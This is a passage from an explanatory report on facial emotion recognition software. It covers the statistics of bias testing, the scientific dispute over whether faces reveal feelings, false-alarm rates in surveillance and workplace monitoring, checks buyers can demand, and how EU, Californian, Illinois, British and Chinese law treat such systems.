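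Taking more photographs of each person helps less than finding more people, because a face that is hard to read in one picture is often hard to read in the next. If $m$ is the number of photographs per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between changes in the same person's results, the required number of photographs grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With seven photographs each and a correlation of 0.1, the test would need about 2,290 matched pairs of photographs from 327 people in each group, or about 570 people in each group if the correlation were 0.3. These numbers are for a result averaged over all seven expressions, and finding a 5-point difference for fear alone would take about 1,430 people per group.

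Testing every expression separately for age, gender and race means at least 21 comparisons, and about one would look significant by chance even if masks affected everyone equally, so the tester should choose the main comparison in advance. A supplier that reports "no significant difference" should also give the confidence interval for the difference. With 300 people per group and one matched pair each, a measured difference of zero is compatible with a true difference of more than 7 points in either direction.

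## Judging surveillance and workplace uses

The tests described so far compare a model's label with what annotators see in a face. Security staff and employers usually want to know whether a person is actually angry, unhappy at work or about to cause trouble. If faces don't reliably show what people feel, a model could match the annotators every time and still be useless to them.

### Does a face show what someone feels?

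The best-known critique is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), which reviewed the evidence on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. A summary by the publisher, the Association for Psychological Science, lists four conditions for inferring an emotion from a face. People must reliably make the face when they feel the emotion, and rarely make it when they don't. Both patterns must hold across studies and populations, and there must be good evidence that the people studied really felt the emotion.

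Surveillance depends most on specificity, because the software infers anger from a scowl, but specificity also has the least evidence. Barrett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which people made the predicted face in an average of 19% of emotional episodes, with averages for individual emotions from 15% to 25%. But most of the studies didn't report how often the same face appeared without the emotion, so the meta-analysis has no overall figure for specificity.

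A Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the mouth corners, is not a reliable sign of happiness, though it is supposed to be one. People can produce one on purpose when they aren't happy, and they often do so to signal friendliness or submission. Happy people often don't smile this way. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 did. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than how happy the winners said they were.

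The opposing view draws most on Paul Ekman's cross-cultural research, which *From seeing to showing* recounts. In one experiment, members of the Fore people of Papua New Guinea heard short emotional stories and showed the face they would make in each. American students then watched videos of nine of them and chose among six emotions, so guessing would be right 17% of the time. The students identified the intended emotion in 73% of happy poses, 68% of sad, 51% of angry and 46% of disgusted ones, but in only 27% of surprised and 18% of fearful ones.

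This is evidence that distant cultures share some ideas about what an emotional face looks like. It doesn't show what people's faces do when they are angry, because the Fore were posing. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that psychologists have often confused the two. Two-thirds of the face perception studies from 2000 to 2020 that they surveyed used pictures from four sources, and most of those pictures were posed. Ekman's own theory also allows for a mismatch between feeling and expression, since it includes "display rules", the social norms that lead people to hide or exaggerate what they feel.

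Researchers later disagreed about how to interpret the same numbers. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, found an average co-occurrence of 0.13 between an emotion and its full predicted expression, and 0.23 when they also counted partial expressions. The intensity of the reported emotion correlated with the intensity of the expression at 0.30 on average. They concluded that the six emotions don't reliably co-occur with their predicted faces. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), calls the association substantial because it is larger than 76% of the meta-analytic effects previously reported in personality and social psychology.

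Both readings can be right. With a correlation of 0.30, differences in reported emotion account for about 9% of the differences in expression. That may be a strong relationship by the standards of social psychology, but it is far too weak for judging what a stranger feels from one picture.

The link between felt and displayed emotion can be stronger in a familiar setting. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions* followed tennis players during matches. The intensity of the emotion they felt correlated with the intensity they showed at 0.58 after points they won and 0.64 after points they lost. The researchers compared each player with the same player at other moments and knew who had just won the point, information that a station camera doesn't provide.

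Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner also defend a link between expression and emotion, but not the six-emotion model behind most FER labels. In *Mapping the Passions*, published alongside the 2019 critique, they argue with Disa Sauter and Jessica Tracy that people express more than 20 emotions through the face, voice and body, in ways that vary with culture and situation. An abstract on the website of Hume AI, which sells audio-analysis software, adds that emotions often blend and have no sharp boundaries. In *Debate*, Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression.

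Newer work in this tradition uses much larger samples. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. A pattern that holds across that many videos can still be a poor guide to what one person feels. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 5,833 people in six countries imitate expressions from photographs and rate their meaning. They found 28 dimensions. The experiment measured what expressions convey to people, so it can't show how the people in the photographs felt. The first affiliation listed on the paper is Hume AI, which has a commercial interest in the subject.

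Even actors' expressions are less uniform than the emotion labels imply. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios covering 13 kinds of emotion. The actors portrayed fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity, but not anger or any of the other emotions.

The evidence therefore supports a modest link between facial expressions and emotions, which is strongest when the observer knows the person and the situation. It gives little support to products that assign one of seven emotions to a stranger based on their face.

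Inferring intentions requires a further step, since an angry person may have no plan to hurt anyone and a thief may be calm. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* argues that whether an emotion comes with a visible expression depends on the advantages and disadvantages of showing it to others. Someone planning a crime has a reason to show no emotion. Nevertheless, according to Barrett and colleagues, agents of the FBI and the Transportation Security Administration learned to look for emotional expressions to catch terrorists.

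### Why most alarms would be wrong

A system that searches for rare expressions would mostly flag the wrong people, even if looking angry were all that mattered. In the seven-model comparison by Hosseini and colleagues, ViT recognised 64.3% of angry faces and labelled 4.7% of neutral ones angry. If a camera watched 10,000 passers-by, of whom 100 looked angry and the rest neutral, a system with those rates would correctly flag 64 angry people and wrongly flag 465 neutral ones, so about 12% of its alarms would be right.

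With $\pi$ for the share of people who look angry, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the share of neutral faces labelled angry, the general formula is:

$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}$$

The table applies it to 10,000 passers-by in several situations. POSTER, a more accurate model in the same comparison, recognised 63.5% of angry faces and labelled 2.5% of neutral ones angry. One of Wang's models labelled 29% of older people's neutral faces angry. The last row uses that rate and assumes that recall stays at 64.3%.

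| Situation | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, 100 people look angry | 64 | 465 | 12% |
| POSTER, 100 people look angry | 64 | 248 | 20% |
| ViT, 500 people look angry | 322 | 447 | 42% |
| ViT, 10 people look angry | 6 | 470 | 1% |
| Older people only, 100 look angry | 64 | 2,871 | 2% |

If 1% of people look angry, ViT could mislabel no more than 0.65% of neutral faces as angry for at least half of its alarms to be correct. Its actual rate is about seven times that.

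The figure of roughly 2,900 false alarms for older people isn't directly comparable with ViT's 465, because it comes from a different model, POSTER++ trained on AffectNet, and a different set of photographs. In the same test, POSTER++ recognised 90.5% of young adults' neutral faces, so it called at most 9.5% of them angry, which would mean at most 940 false alarms. POSTER++ would therefore raise at least three times as many false alarms for older people as for young adults.

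All these rates come from test photographs. Hosseini and colleagues' validation images come from the same four collections as their training images, and Wang's are posed studio portraits. Hosseini and colleagues also trained a CNN on three of the collections and tested it on the fourth. Accuracy fell from 57.0% on those three to 45.9% when the fourth was AffectNet, but rose from 54.1% to 71.2% when it was FER-2013. A new source of images can therefore raise or lower accuracy considerably.

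In street camera footage, many faces would be small, blurred or seen from above, and the detector would miss some of them. Crowds also contain more than angry and neutral faces. ViT labelled 1.4% of happy faces angry, but 8.3% of sad ones and 20.8% of disgusted ones, so the number of false alarms would depend on the expressions in the crowd.

Masks could increase or reduce the number of false alarms, since the two models that Zheng and colleagues trained on uncovered faces erred in opposite directions. A system that labeled nearly every masked face neutral would raise few alarms and might appear to work well, but it would detect almost nothing.

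In video, the system may score the same face many times, which gives it more chances to make an error. If it checks five frames and raises an alarm when any one of them looks angry, a 4.7% error rate per frame could grow to 21% per person. That figure assumes independent errors, but errors on neighbouring frames usually resemble each other, so the real increase would be smaller. Requiring several frames to agree would reduce false alarms but cause the system to miss brief expressions.

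A correct alarm in this example means only that someone looks angry. Barrett told a newspaper that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry (*Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions*, The Times, 2019). Suppose 120 of the 10,000 passers-by are angry. About 30 of them would look it, so the other 70 angry-looking people would be scowling for some other reason, such as bright sun. If the remaining angry people look neutral, ViT would flag about 24 of the 120 and miss 96. Fewer than 5% of its 530 alarms would concern an angry person.

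### Police stations and railway stations

At an exhibition in Beijing in June 2026, Chinese firms showed equipment that they said could help police assess a suspect's physical health, mental state and risk level (Zhang, 2026, *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*). One exhibit, a camera from the surveillance company Tiandy, estimates heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen and blood flow for up to six people at once after they stand in front of it for about 10 seconds. Tiandy recommends it for rooms where people wait for interrogation and says its results are more than 90% accurate.

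That figure comes from the company and concerns vital signs, so it isn't evidence that the camera can read emotions. A buyer also can't learn from a single percentage how far off a blood-pressure reading might be. Even an exact reading wouldn't show its cause, because innocent people's hearts may also beat faster before a police interrogation. Some of the system's other functions are easier to justify and check. Tiandy says it can warn of a medical crisis and detect when officers leave a detainee unattended.

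Earlier reports describe police testing emotion recognition in Xinjiang, the region of western China where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. In 2021 the BBC reported that a software engineer said he had installed emotion recognition cameras in police stations there. The report, which relied on his testimony and photographs, is evidence of how police used the technology but doesn't show whether it worked.

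WIRED reported in 2024 that Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's rail infrastructure, had tried Amazon's image-analysis software on pictures of passengers at stations. The software estimated their age, gender and emotion. Documents about the trials mentioned measuring passenger satisfaction and raising advertising revenue. No test of the emotion labels against passengers' own reports appears to be public. A short survey of the same passengers could have provided one, and would also have measured satisfaction more directly than a camera.

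### Monitoring workers

Vendors often claim that their workplace products do more than label expressions. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* lists recruitment among the most frequently cited uses, but also describes products that monitor people throughout their employment. Some use cameras or voice recordings, while others use sensors in headsets, hard hats or chest straps.

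Companies' interest in emotion-detection technology is easier to establish than their use of it. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) lists patents filed by Microsoft for recording expressions and body language in meetings, and by Amazon and Nvidia for detecting emotion from sound. Meta has patented a wearable device that analyses its wearer's emotions. Most patents never become products, so these show only what companies have considered. The article also cites an estimate by the consulting firm Gartner that nearly two-thirds of large US companies monitor employees in some form, but that includes logging keystrokes and tracking locations.

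The same article describes a prototype that the office-rental company WeWork built to track people's moods in its buildings. An uncomfortable smile was enough to get a high score. This is a single anecdote, but it illustrates a general problem with rewarding expressions, which people can produce on demand. Workers who know that the camera counts smiles will smile more, and the score will measure their compliance.

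The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows* describes how the journalist Ellen Cushing ran MorphCast, a program that analyses facial expressions, during a meeting with her boss. It reported that she was generally "amused", "determined" and "interested", and occasionally "impatient". Most people in most meetings could find some truth in such a result, so it is weak evidence that the program works, though it may sound convincing. A proper test would compare the program's reports with notes that people made before seeing them.

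Several other products in the article don't read faces, so evidence about FER can't show whether they work. The insurer MetLife monitors the pitch and tone of call-centre workers' voices, and Burger King is testing a headset chatbot that rates how friendly employees are. Imentiv does analyse job candidates' faces, along with their voices. To show that this helps with hiring, a supplier would need to score candidates, hide the scores from the people making the hiring decisions, and later check whether the scores predicted how well those hired did the job.

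Errors can also spread when employers combine data. Personnel Today's *New warning over use of AI as emotional recognition arrives* describes a report on management software that can cross-reference workers' moods with sickness records and other information. If such software misclassifies an older worker's resting face as sad every day, the repeated error will look like consistent evidence of a problem.

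Jeffrey Stanton, a professor of information studies quoted in the Irish Times, sees a possible use for cameras that track expressions, as long as employers don't use them for negative feedback. He also thinks workers are less likely to object if they take part in the decision. These conditions would reduce the harm from errors without making the labels more accurate.

### Uses with a better case

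Some uses are easier to justify because they benefit the person being observed, do little harm when the system makes a mistake, or don't require the system to infer a feeling.

In elder care, researchers hope to detect low mood and cognitive decline early. Wang cites an estimate that about 15% of people aged 70 or over have a mental disorder. Residents may be unable to describe how they feel, and staff can't watch everyone all the time. But residents are less likely than other users to notice a misreading, question it or opt out. Comparing a resident's face with their usual expression would make more sense than applying a general label, because a face the model always labels sad would no longer trigger an alert. This approach would still need testing, because illness and medication can change a face too.

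Driver monitoring avoids much of the dispute over emotion. An overview on longform.social calls safety the most defensible reason for companies to use emotion-reading software. Its example is a system that detects a truck driver dozing off and sounds an alarm or has the autopilot pull over. Closed eyes and a nodding head are directly visible, and developers can test the system on recordings of drivers who really fell asleep. The usual seven FER labels don't include sleepiness, so a high score on RAF-DB would not be relevant evidence. Claims that the same camera can detect an angry driver need separate evidence.

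The apparent expression is often what blind people want to know, because it is what a sighted person would see. In *Masked Face Emotion Recognition Based on Facial Landmarks and Deep Learning Approaches*, Mukhiddinov, Djuraev and colleagues (2023) designed smart glasses that take a picture on request. A phone sends the picture to a server, which returns the expression label as speech. The wearer can treat the label as a hint and check it by talking to the person.

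Mukhiddinov and colleagues report 69.3% accuracy on AffectNet faces with synthetic masks. Leading models score lower than that on uncovered faces in the usual seven-label test, so the researchers probably used an easier mix of images or labels. The result therefore doesn't show how well the glasses would work with real masks. The people in the pictures also have a stake in how the glasses are used, since images of their faces go to a server.

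Workers can also use FER on themselves. *MindMirror* (Luo, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a program that suggests a label from a webcam picture and lets the user correct it before saving it. The program then asks where the user is stuck and suggests a next step. It stores its records mainly on the user's own computer. Extra training raised the accuracy of its ViT from 59.7% to 94.5% on 6,767 images. That is far above what leading models achieve on ordinary internet photographs, which suggests that the images were unusually easy or resembled the training set. The user study had only six participants. Still, the design limits the damage from errors because users know the right answer and can correct the label.

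### What to demand before use

A buyer can settle most of the following points in a trial during which nobody acts on the system's output.

1. Evidence for the actual purpose. The supplier should state in writing what decision the label will inform. If the purpose is to prevent violence, the trial should show that alarms come before violent incidents more often than chance would predict, and more often than staff could manage without the system. Agreement with annotators is not enough.

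2. A test on local footage. It should use the cameras, lighting, face detector and software version that the site will use. Several people should label the faces without seeing the system's answers, and faces that the detector misses should stay in the count. Measuring a false-alarm rate of about 4.7% to within 1 point takes about 1,720 neutral faces, each from a different person. Recall is harder to measure. If 1% of people look angry, footage of 10,000 passers-by contains only about 100 angry faces, which would give ViT's recall a margin of about 9 points either way.

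3. Separate results for masked and uncovered faces in each age, gender and skin-tone group. Each result should include recall, the false-alarm rate and the number of faces. The buyer also needs the share of alarms that are right at the site's own mix of expressions. If there are too few masked older people in the footage to test, the supplier has no basis for claiming that the system works for them.

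4. Calibration at the site. Confidence that is accurate on a test set can be badly wrong where the expression is rarer. About 8% of the faces in Hosseini and colleagues' collections are angry. Suppose a model gives some faces a 50% probability of anger, and half of them are indeed angry. If only 1% of people at the site look angry, and angry and other faces otherwise look as they did in the test, only about 10% of the faces with that score will be angry. The supplier can correct for this, but only after estimating how common each expression is locally. Wang found that the RAF-DB models' confidence was less reliable for older people, so this check needs separate results by age as well.

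5. An option to give no answer. The system should withhold the label when confidence is low, the face is too small or a mask hides too much. This has a cost. If a stricter threshold lowered recall to 30% and the false-alarm rate to 0.5%, the example with 10,000 passers-by would produce about 80 alarms, of which 38% would be right, but the system would miss 70 of the 100 angry faces. The supplier should report how often each group gets no answer, and staff should never treat a missing label as suspicious.

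6. Human review that can change the outcome. Staff should judge the face and the situation before they see the label, and some of the faces they review should be ones that raised no alarm. Otherwise they may simply agree with the software. They also need enough time. A station with 50,000 passers-by a day would get about 2,650 alarms at ViT's rates, and spending 30 seconds on each would take 22 hours.

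Human reviewers, like the models, read masked faces and older faces less accurately. A reviewer looking at the same still picture has no better access to what the person feels than the model does. Reviewers can add the most by looking at what the person is doing, and if that is enough to decide whether to step in, the expression label may not be needed.

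## What the law allows

Few of the tests buyers should demand are legally required yet. As of December 2026, European Union law bans software that infers the emotions of workers and students, with narrow exceptions. It allows most other emotion recognition if the operator tells people about it, and detailed duties on accuracy and bias begin in December 2027. California has passed its own ban on inferring employees' emotions with software.

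### When an expression label becomes emotion recognition

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The definition excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile or a frown, unless someone uses it to infer an emotion.

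*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, gives examples of what counts as emotion recognition. Software counts if it concludes that a person is happy or infers from the lack of a smile that an employee is unhappy, but not if a broadcaster uses it to count how often its newsreaders smile. Calling the result an "attitude" doesn't exempt the software from the rules. The guidelines aren't binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*, so a court could interpret the rules differently.

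A supplier of FER software will find it hard to argue that its labels describe only the apparent expression if the product returns "happy" or "angry", since the Act's list of emotions includes happiness, sadness, anger, surprise and disgust. The argument is stronger for a product that reports only "mouth corners raised", but it fails if a manager reads the output as a measure of mood. The legal status of the same network can therefore depend on how the buyer uses it.

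A second dispute concerns the term "biometric data". In the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, it covers only data that can confirm who someone is. The AI Act's definition has no such condition, and the European Commission applies the broader meaning. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* objects that, according to one of the Act's recitals, the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. Under the narrower meaning, many FER systems would escape the ban, because a model that sorts cropped faces into seven labels usually identifies nobody. A buyer would be unwise to rely on that reading while the Commission rejects it.

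### The ban at work and in education

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers both selling and using a system for this purpose. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban also binds suppliers outside the EU if their customers use the output in the EU.

The European Commission interprets "workplace" broadly to include shops, cars, home offices and video calls, and extends protection to contractors, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. Software that scores candidates' faces in interviews or tracks a team's mood on video calls is therefore illegal in the EU. A call centre may monitor its customers' anger but not its agents'. It may let agents use such a tool for their own training if the results never reach the personnel department or affect their jobs.

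Schools, universities and training institutions may not infer students' interest or attention. Eye tracking to catch cheating in an online exam is allowed, as long as the software doesn't also look for anxiety.

The law makes an exception for medical and safety reasons, which the Commission reads narrowly. "Safety" means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. An employer must show an explicit need, check whether something less intrusive would work, and use the data only for that purpose. General monitoring of stress, burnout or depression doesn't qualify. Monitoring stress or concentration might qualify where a lapse would be dangerous, for example when someone is operating dangerous machinery.

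The guidelines are less clear about assistive devices. They place tools that help blind employees within the medical exception, but they also limit therapeutic uses to certified medical devices. An employer who wanted to provide the smart glasses that Mukhiddinov and colleagues designed would need advice on whether the glasses need certification.

### Which duties apply now

Emotion recognition outside work and education counts as "high-risk" under the AI Act, so it is legal but subject to detailed duties. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, postponed them because technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready.

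| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that emotion recognition is operating | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for other emotion recognition | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in certain regulated products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

Older systems get even more time. A supplier that lawfully sells at least one unit of a model before the high-risk duties begin can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A police force that buys a system in 2027 could therefore use it for more than two years before the high-risk duties apply.

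Until then, the main specific duty is to inform people. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the operator has to disclose that the system is running but not what it is for. The duty also covers recordings that the operator analyses later. Operators that breach it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* notes that informing people doesn't make a banned use legal.

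Data protection law applies in every case, so a buyer who complies with the AI Act can still break the GDPR. The GDPR restricted emotion recognition systems before the AI Act existed. In 2022 the Hungarian regulator found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to analyse emotions in the voices of customers and employees. It ordered the bank to stop, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

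### Four cases under EU law

**A mask detector at a hospital door** is the easiest use to approve. It infers no emotion, and the European Commission excludes clothes and accessories from the AI Act's rules on sorting people by biometric data. The Commission gives scarves and crosses as examples, and face masks should also count. The hospital still needs a lawful basis under the GDPR for filming people. If the detector passes each face to an expression model, the Act's ban on inferring emotions at work applies, because nurses and cleaners use the same door. If the system estimates visitors' age or gender, the hospital must also inform them.

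**A camera rating shop workers' mood** is illegal. The guidelines give the very similar example of a supermarket tracking whether its employees are happy. Pointing the camera at customers is not banned, but the shop must inform them and make sure that it isn't tracking staff. Excluding staff may be difficult because they appear in the same picture as customers. A shop that only counted its workers' smiles could cite the newsreader example, but using the count to judge how cheerful they were would be inferring an emotion.

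**Police scanning a crowd for anger** are usually outside the ban, because a crowd is neither a workplace nor a school. Under the guidelines, measuring the general noise and mood of a place does not count as inferring emotions, but looking for angry faces does. FER software therefore infers emotions even if it reports only a total, since it has to classify each face first. Stewards and station staff will also appear in the footage. The Commission accepts this if they aren't the target, but the operator must try to avoid screening them and ensure that any screening doesn't harm them.

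The police may not even have to put up a notice, because the AI Act's notice requirement exempts systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime. The Act's ban on using only profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime could still apply. The European Commission allows software that flags dangerous behaviour in a crowd if a human meaningfully assesses the result. An angry face is much weaker evidence than dangerous behaviour, so officers who used it to predict violence would be taking a legal risk as well as a practical one.

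**A driver-fatigue monitor** is allowed, even for professional drivers, because fatigue is a physical state. The emotion ban and the duty to inform people about emotion recognition don't apply, but vehicle safety and data protection law do. If the supplier adds a feature that detects angry drivers, that feature counts as emotion recognition in a workplace. The employer would then need the safety exception to use it and could not use its records in an appraisal.

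### Does EU law require results for masked faces or by group?

From December 2027, the high-risk rules in the AI Act will require suppliers to state a system's accuracy and how they measured it. Suppliers will also have to describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, "when appropriate", how well the system performs for particular groups. Test data will have to be sufficiently representative of the people and setting the system is meant for.

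The Act doesn't mention masks or set a minimum accuracy. But masks are an obvious foreseeable circumstance, so a supplier selling to hospitals would find it hard to justify not reporting how much accuracy falls when people wear them. Whether suppliers must report results for each group is less certain, because they can argue about what is "appropriate". These duties don't require suppliers to report how much accuracy falls with masks within each group, so a supplier could give one figure for masks and another for older people without testing older people in masks.

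The law now makes it easier for buyers to test systems for bias themselves. The GDPR gives data about race special protection, and the original AI Act let only suppliers of high-risk systems process such data to look for bias. In 2026 the European Union extended this permission to organisations that use the systems, and to other kinds of AI, where it is strictly necessary. The safeguards include deleting the data afterwards and not passing it to others, so a buyer may have to run the test in-house and send the supplier only the results.

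The Act also bans software that infers individuals' race from their biometric data. The European Commission explains that labelling a lawfully acquired dataset is exempt, including to check that it represents all groups equally. This exemption appears to cover using DeepFace to sort lawfully acquired test photographs, but it would not cover using the program on passers-by.

### California and Illinois

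California's governor signed Assembly Bill 1883 on 30 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) bars employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict anyone's emotional state, or to collect data from their nervous systems. It sets no starting date, so under the state's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The penalty is up to $500 per violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 200 employees, the total could reach $100,000, but the law doesn't specify whether to count by person, by day or by scan. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and courts can also award punitive damages. The law's text mentions employees recovering the penalty, and the California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) interprets the bill as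 letting them sue.

Unlike the EU's ban, this one doesn't depend on biometric data, so it should also cover software that infers mood from employees' emails. But it protects "employees" and doesn't mention job applicants or students, so it is narrower than the EU's in that respect.

The safety clause is poorly drafted. It says the ban does not prevent an employer from using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. This could mean that safety tools may infer emotions, or only that they remain legal if they don't. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version describes a safety clause that applied only to tools that did not infer emotions. The final text omits that condition, which favours the first reading, but a cautious employer would wait for a court or the Labor Commissioner to settle the question. The law also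 exempts aircraft and defence work where federal rules or contracts make surveillance reasonably necessary.

Earlier versions of the bill also restricted inferences from the way people walk. GovBuddy's summary still lists this restriction, along with limits on facial recognition, but the law as signed contains neither.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies, whatever their purpose, to give written notice and obtain a written release before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Much as in Europe, whether the law covers FER depends on whether the data can identify someone. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the law doesn't cover face data that can't identify anyone. It might therefore not apply to a system that measures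 landmarks and discards them, but it probably would apply to one that links expressions to named employees.

Neither state's law requires a supplier to show accuracy for masked faces or for any group.

### Britain and China

Britain has no equivalent of the EU ban, so general data protection law applies. In October 2022 its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned organisations that emotion analysis risks discrimination, and said it had yet to see such technology meet data protection requirements. A British buyer would probably have to prove that a system is necessary and fair. Accuracy results for each group would be useful evidence of fairness, but there is no fixed test for those results or for performance on masked faces.

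China's facial recognition rules, in force since June 2025, concern identifying people. Operators must have a specific purpose and a real need, and must assess the effects on privacy. In public places, they may install the equipment only where public security requires it, and must put up signs. Software that labels expressions without identifying anyone may fall outside these rules, although China's general law on personal information still applies. The rules set no accuracy standard for expression labels.

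### Should the law ban emotion recognition or regulate it?

The EU's two data protection bodies wanted a much wider ban. In a joint opinion quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum, they called inferring emotions with AI "highly undesirable" and would have allowed it only for specific purposes such as health or research. The AI Act's own reasons largely support that position. It cites limited reliability, a lack of specificity and differences between cultures, which are just as serious in a railway station as in an office.

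Lawmakers limited the ban to work and education because of the imbalance of power there, which makes it hard for an employee to refuse to be filmed. But someone stopped by the police can't easily refuse either, and may have more to lose. The imbalance explains why workers need protection, but it is a weaker explanation for why people in crowds get less.

Supporters of regulated use can point out that a broad ban would also cover aids for blind people and software used in therapy. Employers also complain about the effect on ordinary management. The California Farm Bureau says AB 1883 severely restrains workplace safety and management tools, though the final ban on emotion inference does not affect most time-tracking and access systems. A more general argument is that poor accuracy justifies demanding evidence rather than banning a technology that might improve.

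Better accuracy would answer only some of the objections. A camera that read workers' feelings perfectly would be more intrusive than one that guessed, so the case for a workplace ban doesn't depend on the error rate. For other uses, regulation is a reasonable alternative to a ban if it makes suppliers prove that their systems work. The AI Act won't require that proof until December 2027, and until then a shop that wants to read its customers' faces has to do little more than comply with data protection law and put up a notice.
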